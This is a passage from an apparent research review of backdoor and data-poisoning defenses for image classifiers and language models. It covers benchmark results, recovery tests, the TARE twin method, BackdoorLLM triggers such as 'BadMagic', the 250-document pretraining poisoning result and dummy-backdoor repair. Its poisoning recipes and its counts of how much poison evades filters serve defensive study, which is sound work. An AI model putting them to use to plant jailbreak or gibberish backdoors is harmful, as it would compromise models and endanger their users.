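| Synthetic | 88.4% / 0.5% | 86.2% / 3.2% | 87.8% / 0.8% |
| External | 82.7% / 0.0% | 76.4% / 1.7% | 79.7% / 0.8% |

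All four sources were good enough to remove this backdoor, but fine-tuning lost 12 more points of clean accuracy with the external images than with the reserved ones. ANP lost about half as much, presumably because it changes fewer of the model's weights. Clean accuracy can fall much further on a harder dataset. When FT-SAM repaired a BadNets model on Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, the ASR was 0.04 percent but clean accuracy was only 15.4 percent.

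Images the model had already seen preserved clean accuracy best with every repair, but they were sometimes worse at removing the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning against the Blended attack worked better with unseen images. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights further from their backdoored values.

Wei and colleagues list BackdoorBench among the work that uses seen images, which may help explain fine-tuning's poor results there. Fine-tuning might have done better with reserved images.

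Wei and colleagues also propose Guided Input Calibration to make unfamiliar data less harmful. It slightly alters each clean image until the backdoored model classifies it more confidently, and the repair then uses the altered images. With external images, it raised clean accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.4 to 85.1 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy after FT-SAM from 15.4 to 39.6 percent, but the model was still badly damaged.

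The seen images in these experiments contain no poison, which is better than a real defender could expect. A defender would have to select them with a filter, and the Meta-Sift experiments showed that eight poisoned images among 1,000 can ruin an I-BAU repair.

Filters that use trusted data need the same test. If the mislabeled images in Confusion Training look different from the training set, the network may forget how to classify those images but still recognize the clean training images, and the filter would then flag the clean ones. With SCR, a difference in lighting could enlarge every residual. Qi and colleagues varied the number of trusted images for Confusion Training, but a fair equivalent of the repair test would also vary the source of those images and then retrain the model. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering need no trusted images, so this problem doesn't affect them.

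### Repaired models that regain the backdoor

A low ASR shows that the trigger doesn't work at the moment, but the backdoor may still be in the model. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily repaired models regain their backdoors. The tests covered five repair methods, including ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

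All five repairs had achieved a low ASR, but all five models quickly regained the backdoor. The average ASR rose by about 82 points for ANP and 85 for FST, a form of fine-tuning that moves the final layer away from its backdoored weights. In the same test, ASR stayed low for a model that had never been poisoned and for one repaired with real triggered images and their correct labels, a repair that a defender can't make without knowing the trigger. These two controls make it unlikely that the five repaired models were learning a new backdoor from scratch.

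Min and colleagues found that the repaired models' weights were still too close to those of the backdoored model, so they proposed a repair called PAM that pushes the weights further away. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports that a second 2024 paper, by Mingli Zhu, Liang and Wu, also found that backdoors can lie dormant after a defense and later become active again.

Two years later, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The repairs tested included PAM and the paper's own method, BI-BAU. BI-BAU searches for image changes that imitate the backdoor without altering what the image shows, then trains the model to ignore them. The "ideal repair" in the table uses real triggered images. The undefended models had an average clean accuracy of 90.3 percent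 and an ASR of 97 percent.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Ideal repair | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU had the lowest ASR of the five older repairs before the recovery test and the highest after it, so the ordinary ASR is a poor predictor of a repair's durability. PAM did better than the other four, but its ASR still rose by 32 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to PAM's reliance on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, which can be inaccurate when the backdoor uses largely the same features as the normal task. BI-BAU came close to the ideal repair, but its own designers ran the comparison, and the method reduced clean accuracy by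 six points.

Recovery varied more across attacks than the averages suggest. After ANP, the BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 0.6 percent, and the recovery test raised it to only 3.6 percent. Narcissus still had an ASR of 97.5 percent after ANP, so its 99.3 percent after the test reflects a failed repair rather than a recovered backdoor. The ideal repair also failed the test against Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers. Its ASR rose from 2.6 to 70.8 percent. Such a trigger may be easy for any model to learn, so each attack needs its own never-poisoned control.

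*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with much the same result. Models repaired with Fine-Pruning and CLP soon regained a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after repair with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method.

The main recovery test overstates the danger if the owner never trains the model again and the attacker can't change its weights. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker can only query the model. Average attack success rates were lower, between 31 and 56 percent for the five older repair methods, but still too high to ignore.

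These papers tested repaired models but did not test models retrained on filtered data. Retraining after perfect filtering would produce a model much like the never-poisoned control, which is a strong argument for retraining. But a real filter leaves some poison behind, so a retrained model with a low ASR may still have learned a weak version of the backdoor, which could return as easily as one in a repaired model. Checking this would require running the same recovery test on the repaired model, the filter-and-retrain model, the oracle-filtered model and a never-poisoned model.

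### The never-poisoned twin

Some repairs would lower the accuracy of any model, backdoored or not, so a two-point drop in clean accuracy after a repair isn't necessarily caused by removing the backdoor. Abad and colleagues had already recommended testing defenses without an attack, and *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) uses that idea to measure the accuracy lost to the repair itself.

For each poisoned model, they train a twin with the same architecture, settings and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They then apply the same defense to both models. The accuracy that the twin loses is called the tare, after the weight of a container that a scale subtracts:

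tare = twin's clean accuracy before the defense − twin's clean accuracy after it

BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on 50,000 images of which ten were poisoned. Xu and colleagues use a twin only if its attack success rate is below 5 percent. When they trained twins with no poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

Their main test used BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 10 percent poisoning rate, with PreAct-ResNet18 and 11 random seeds. The table gives average losses in percentage points. The losses for ANP, Fine-Pruning and ABL are calculated from the published components.

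| Defense | Reported cost (poisoned model) | Tare (twin) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ANP | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| SAU | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

The twin can lose more accuracy than the poisoned model because it starts higher. SAU lowered the poisoned model from about 91.6 to 90.3 percent and the twin from 93.7 to 91.0 percent. The two models ended less than a percentage point apart, so most of the difference in loss came from their starting accuracies. Xu and colleagues don't simply subtract the tare from the reported accuracy loss, because they can't tell from the data how much of the remainder is due to removing the backdoor.

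Neural Cleanse falsely detected a trigger in 5 of the 11 twins, and its repair lowered the accuracy of those five by an average of 2.7 points. ABL's large loss is also surprising, since Li and colleagues reported a loss of less than one point on clean CIFAR-10 data. ABL destroyed 41 of 50 twins across all the attacks Xu and colleagues tried with it. BackdoorBench's settings may be partly responsible.

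ANP's tare depends on how the defender chooses the pruning threshold. The 2.5-point figure is for a threshold chosen by looking at the ASR, which a real defender can't do. With a rule that ignores the ASR, the tare was 6.4 points. The amount of clean data also affects the tare. In a separate set of experiments, Fine-Pruning lowered clean models' accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1 percent of the training data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

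Someone who repairs a downloaded model as a precaution usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If the probability is p, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

SAU has a smaller reported performance drop than NAD. But if only one model in ten has a backdoor, the expected drop is about 2.6 points for SAU and 0.5 for NAD. Xu and colleagues found ranking reversals like this with BadNets, but none that held up with WaNet or Blended.

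### A training setting that looks like a free repair

The twins also revealed a problem in BackdoorBench. Training usually starts with large changes to the weights and ends with small ones, which improves the final accuracy. For three of its attacks, WaNet, Input-aware and BPP, the configuration files schedule the first reduction in the size of these changes for epoch 100, but training stops at that epoch. The reduction therefore never happens, and the undefended models are undertrained. The attacks' original code used the same schedule but trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

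Fine-tuning then completes the model's training, so the defense appears to improve clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the tare averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. A negative tare means that the twin became more accurate.

| Attack | Schedule | Twin before defense | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | No reduction (as supplied) | 91.5% | −1.8 |
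| WaNet | Gradual reduction | 94.2% | +0.8 |
| BadNets | Gradual reduction (as supplied) | 93.7% | +0.5 |
| BadNets | No reduction | 91.1% | −2.1 |

The change from gain to loss depended on the schedule, not the attack. The evidence for this is strong because the researchers changed only the schedule. They found the same reversal with BPP, CIFAR-100 and a second architecture, although several of their predictions about its exact size were wrong.

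The ranking of defenses against a single attack barely changes, since they all start from the same model. Averages over several attacks are less reliable. In BackdoorBench's 2022 results, fine-tuning appeared to lower clean accuracy by only 0.1 points on average, but that average includes WaNet and Input-aware. For a repair called TSBD, the reported average clean accuracy was higher than that of the undefended models. When Xu and colleagues reran TSBD on WaNet twins, clean accuracy rose 1.1 points with the faulty schedule and fell 2.6 points with the corrected one.

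### Twins for filters

The eight defenses in the main test include no plain filter, but Xu and colleagues also reran CGD, which separates poisoned from clean training data using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The CGD paper had reported a 3.4-point improvement in clean accuracy against WaNet. On the matching models that were never poisoned, CGD raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points with the faulty schedule and lowered it by 0.4 with the corrected one, so most of the reported improvement did not come from removing poison.

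For other filters, Qi and colleagues' runs on unpoisoned data come close to a twin test. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 0.4 to 2.8 points for filtering and retraining, 6.7 for NAD and 11.2 for Fine-Pruning. Both repairs' losses are far higher than their tares in *TARE*, so the results clearly depend heavily on the settings.

A proper twin test for a filter would run it on the training set with the original images in place of the poisoned ones, delete whatever it flags, and train a new model on the rest, using the same training schedule as the twin. Otherwise, gains from better training could be mistaken for an effect of the filter, as happened with fine-tuning.

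The tare can also be calculated for each class. For D3 on CIFAR-100, this would help show whether the 25-point loss came from removing the Input-aware backdoor or would have happened to a clean model too. It would also help explain the 0.72-point gain in overall accuracy, which may have come from finishing an undertrained model's training.

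## Filtering and repair in large language models

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, mostly taken from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples. An attacker can poison the data for either stage, but filtering the data and retraining is usually affordable only for fine-tuning. These models also produce free text instead of one of a fixed set of labels, so evaluators have to redefine both ASR and clean accuracy.

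### Measuring success when the output is text

Evaluators judge whether an attack succeeded according to the attacker's goal. A targeted-refusal backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests that contain the trigger, so evaluators search the answers for a phrase such as "I am sorry". A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, so evaluators often count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

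This kind of keyword matching takes little compute, but it can count a nonsense answer to a harmful request as a successful attack because the answer contains no refusal. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether answers complied in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. A grader can recognize nonsense, but it also makes mistakes, and ASRs from papers that use different graders may not be comparable.

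For a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it) )

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability the model gives each one. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

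These rules treat a ruined model very differently. Suppose a repair damages a model so badly that it produces only gibberish:

| Attacker's goal | What counts as a success | Result for the ruined model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | No refusal phrase | 100% ASR |
| Targeted refusal | A refusal phrase | 0% ASR |
| Gibberish after the trigger | Perplexity rises with the trigger | No rise, so no backdoor |

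Evaluators therefore also need to measure normal performance. No single accuracy figure covers everything a language model does, so they use standard benchmarks, perplexity on ordinary text, or MT-Bench, in which a grader rates the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 10. Souly and colleagues define "clean accuracy" as the share of responses to prompts without the trigger that don't show the backdoor behavior, so a model could score 100 percent and still answer every question badly. Their near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for prompts with a string that resembles the trigger, and it shows how specific the backdoor is to the real trigger.

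### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for models that generate text, and its first author also led the work on ABL. It covers eight attacks, seven attacker goals and six models in more than 200 experiments. The goals are wrong sentiment labels, slanted opinions on a topic, targeted refusal, jailbreaks, toxic text, biased text and wrong answers to math problems.

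Five of the attacks poison fine-tuning data. The text version of BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the instruction. VPI begins the instruction with "Discussing OpenAI", and Sleeper begins it with "Current year: 2024". MTBA uses one of these three triggers in each example, while CTBA inserts all three at different places in the same instruction.

The other three attacks leave no poisoned training set to filter. BadEdit changes the model's weights directly, and TA² shifts the model's activations while it runs. BadChain puts misleading worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so repair can't help either.

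BackdoorLLM tests seven defenses, none of which removes examples from the training data, so it doesn't compare filtering with repair. Four of the defenses repair the trained model: fine-tuning, pruning, quantization (storing the weights with less precision) and CROW, which trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer. The other three are applied at inference. One uses GPT-4 to look for triggers in prompts, one changes how randomly the model picks its next token, and CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text.

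Li and colleagues tested the defenses only against the five data-poisoning attacks. The table shows the average ASR over those attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat for every defense except the GPT-4 detector:

| Defense | Targeted refusal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning (repair) | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantization (repair) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (repair) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
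| CROW (repair) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| Randomness setting (inference) | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen (inference) | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The undefended jailbreak figure comes from the paper's main table of attacks. The table of defenses gives 96.1 percent, but its five undefended jailbreak values are identical to those for sentiment labels in the main table, so someone probably copied the wrong column. Li and colleagues also write that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes raised the ASR, which is true only with the main table's lower baseline. With that baseline, none of the four repairs changed the average jailbreak ASR by more than 1.5 points.

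CleanGen's 42.2 percent is better than it looks, because the undefended poisoned models complied with about a third of harmful prompts even without a trigger. Its result for targeted refusal is less certain, because the published ASR values are between 0.03 and 0.13, while a single success on the 200-instruction test set would give 0.5 percent. If the published values are fractions instead of percentages, the average is about 9 percent and CROW did better.

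The result for the randomness setting is also doubtful. Li and colleagues tried values from 0 to 3 and chose 3.0 for targeted refusal. At such a high value, a model tends to write nonsense, which rarely contains a refusal phrase. The reported perplexity is identical to the undefended model's, presumably because they calculated it from the weights and not from text generated at that setting.

Li and colleagues suggest that jailbreak backdoors are harder to remove because their answers vary so much, whereas a refusal backdoor always produces nearly the same phrase. The fine-tuning data may also matter, since the 100 ordinary instructions they used did not train the model to refuse anything.

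In one experiment, a filter that removed three quarters of the 400 poisoned jailbreak examples would probably have achieved very little. With all 400 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87.9 percent for BadNets and 94.9 percent for Sleeper. With only 100, it was still 82.7 percent for BadNets and 85.5 percent for Sleeper.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must poison some percentage of a pretraining corpus, which would make larger models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each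 combination of model size and number of poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

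The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. To save computing time, Souly and colleagues resumed training from a half-trained public model, Pythia-6.9B, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result.

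The evidence for a constant count is strong within this range because Souly and colleagues varied model size and the amount of clean data separately as well as together. But it doesn't make 250 a general threshold, since a backdoor with more complicated behavior might need more examples. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later fine-tuning that makes a model helpful and safe. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive, although a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who devised the gibberish attack, suggests that the attack survives in models of up to 7 billion parameters. An ordinary quality filter could also spot documents with hundreds of random tokens fairly easily, but Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work.

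### What a constant count means for a filter

The earlier calculation for images applies here too. If an attacker plants N poisoned documents, a filter leaves N × (1 − TPR) of them, whatever the size of the corpus. For the gibberish attack, the backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so a cautious defender would aim to leave no more than 100:

| Documents planted | Left at 90% TPR | Left at 99% TPR | TPR needed to leave 100 |
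|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 25 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 99.6% |

An attacker can defeat a mediocre filter by planting more poisoned documents. Even 25,000 of the same average length would be only about 0.016 percent of the largest corpus. A poisoning rate of one in a million after filtering doesn't show that the model is safe, because that rate leaves 260 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 million.

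Corpus size still affects how hard it is to reach a given TPR. For Spectral Signatures, the poisoned group has to stand out more as its share of the data shrinks. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens, which gives about 12 million documents in the smallest corpus and 260 million in the largest. If the filter treated the whole corpus as one class, the condition proved by Tran and colleagues would require the average of 250 poisoned documents to be about 540 standard deviations from the clean average in the smaller corpus and about 2,500 in the larger. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, this kind of filter loses much of its signal in the larger corpus, even though the model learns from the same 250 documents.

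The number of false positives also grows with the corpus. At an FPR of 1 percent, the filter would wrongly flag about 120,000 documents in the smaller corpus and 2.6 million in the larger. A developer can probably accept deleting 1 percent of its web text unread, but having people check 2.6 million documents to find 250 poisoned ones would be much harder.

### Comparisons that remain affordable

A fair comparison of filters and repairs is still practical when the poison enters at fine-tuning, because no pretraining is necessary. The evaluator follows the same filter-and-retrain steps as for images, but fine-tunes a saved copy of the original model on each filtered dataset instead of training from random weights. The defender in this scenario holds both the data and the model, which answers Cui and colleagues' objection to mixing scenarios.

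Testing filters on language model backdoors would take little compute. Li and colleagues planted their jailbreak backdoors with 800 examples and LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Testing their five data-poisoning attacks with four filters, an oracle filter, random removal and the unfiltered data, and running each combination five times, would take 175 short fine-tuning runs. However, half of the 800 examples are poisoned, which would be unfair to any filter that looks for a suspicious minority. Mixing in several thousand ordinary instructions would make the test more realistic and still require little compute.

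Filters for pretraining data are much harder to test, because each one would require a new pretraining run. A smaller model might serve as a substitute, since the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor is nearly constant across model sizes, but nobody seems to have validated this approach. The evaluator would plant known poison in the full corpus, run the filter, count the poisoned documents it misses, and then train a small model on a smaller corpus containing the same number of them. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 600-million-parameter model trained on proportionally fewer tokens needs nearly 500 times less compute than the 13-billion-parameter one. This would test whether the remaining poison can plant a backdoor, but it wouldn't show how the filter's false positives affect the large model's abilities.

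Resuming training from a half-trained model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, is another option that takes little compute, and it can also test a simple repair. When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. It weakened at different speeds in three models that all started with an ASR near 100 percent, depending on how the poison had been spread through training. An evaluator comparing repairs should therefore start every repair from the same poisoned model.

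### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

The repair in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* relies on a similarity between backdoors. The researchers planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors in the same model and measured how each trigger changes the activations h in a given layer:

change(trigger) = average over prompts x of [ h(x with the trigger) − h(x) ]

They compared the two changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as an inserted string and a change of writing style. The model apparently has to make much the same internal switch from refusing to complying, whatever the trigger looks like.

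A defender who receives a finished model can use this without knowing the attacker's trigger:

1. Fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender has chosen, such as "BadMagic". This plants the dummy backdoor. Examples without the trigger teach the model to keep refusing.
2. Fine-tune it again to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

The second step removes the dummy backdoor, and also removes the attacker's backdoor if the two share enough of their mechanism. In the main experiments, the defender used 200 triggered examples for each step. The table compares the method with five other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, listing ASR first and the MT-Bench score second. The attacker's trigger was a long nonsense string, Shakespearean wording or an unusual sentence structure. BEEAR searches for changes in a middle layer that cause harmful answers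 and trains the model to resist them.

| Repair | Nonsense string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% / 5.30 | 92.9% / 5.21 | 77.8% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% / 5.40 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 24.2% / 5.32 |
| Pruning | 74.7% / 5.49 | 91.9% / 5.03 | 70.7% / 5.31 |
| Quantization | 82.8% / 5.12 | 87.9% / 4.91 | 68.7% / 4.84 |
| CROW | 75.8% / 5.16 | 90.9% / 5.31 | 76.8% / 4.89 |
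| BEEAR | 8.1% / 1.59 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 16.2% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% / 5.44 | 7.1% / 5.42 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

BEEAR greatly weakened the nonsense-string backdoor but destroyed most of the model's helpfulness. CROW's weak results agree with its failure on jailbreaks in BackdoorLLM.

The dummy backdoor clearly did best here, though the comparison somewhat favors it. Pruning was a weak alternative because it applied only to the LoRA weights and removed about 0.15 percent of the model's parameters. The comparison also lacked a control that trained the model to refuse requests containing an odd word without first planting a dummy backdoor, which would show how much the planting contributes. The nonsense-string model already failed to refuse a third of the prompts containing "BadMagic" before the defender planted anything, so training it to refuse those prompts might have helped by itself.

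The ASR is also a poor measure of the style backdoor. In another experiment, the defender used Bible-style wording as the dummy trigger. Before that trigger was planted, the models with the nonsense-string and sentence-structure backdoors were already counted as failing to refuse 86 and 83 percent of Bible-style prompts, compared with 5 and 3 percent of plain ones. Even without an archaic-style backdoor, archaic wording seems either to prevent refusals or to keep the keyword matching from detecting them. Some of the 92.9 percent ASR for Shakespearean style may have the same cause, and testing the same model trained without poisoned data would show how much.

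Each attack success rate comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by about one percentage point. Even with zero successes, the true rate could be around 3 percent. The method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, but Mistral's MT-Bench scores fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points when the defender repaired a finished model.

The main limitation is that the defender must know the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's backdoor was a jailbreak, removing the dummy barely affected the jailbreak. The paper suggests planting several dummies with different goals, which would take more resources and might harm the model. It doesn't test the defense against an attacker who deliberately builds a backdoor with an unusual internal mechanism.

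A defender who trains the model can also use the method, by mixing the dummy examples into the suspect data, training on everything, and then removing the dummy backdoor. The ASR was at most about 3 percent for all three triggers and all three model families. The suspect data, 20,000 ordinary instructions and 200 poisoned examples, would be a realistic test for a filter, but the paper doesn't compare its method with one. Neither *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* nor BackdoorLLM tests a data filter and a repair on the same poisoned language model, and Souly and colleagues test attacks rather than competing defenses.

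### Hidden test models in TrojAI

Developers of these repairs usually test them on backdoors they planted themselves, with triggers they know. TrojAI used sequestered evaluation, in which the testers keep the test models secret. Teams sent their software in a container to NIST, which ran it on those models in isolated virtual machines with no network access and sent back scores and logs. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have let people intervene manually and perhaps work out the triggers by inspection.

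NIST also ran submissions on the public training models, so a large gap between a method's two scores would show that its developers had fitted it too closely to the public examples. For repairs, hiding the triggers would also stop developers from choosing a pruning threshold or a randomness setting based on the attack success rate. NIST's approach required more engineering work, because research code often needs its author's help to keep running.

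TrojAI's main task was detecting backdoored models, so its results can't show whether filtering or repair works better. Finding poisoned data was outside the initial scope, and the program explored it only a little. The testers generated 19,264 models over the whole program, about half of them with backdoors. A 2021 language-model round on sentiment classification had 2,664 models, while the 2024 round on repairing instruction-following language models had only 2 public models and 21 hidden ones, so each hidden model was almost 5 percent of the test.

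The same arrangement could include filters if the testers supplied the suspect fine-tuning data and the original model along with the backdoored one. A filter would return a list of examples to delete, and a repair would return new weights. The testers would then fine-tune the original model on the filtered data, using one fixed procedure, and try the hidden triggers on both the resulting model and the repaired one.
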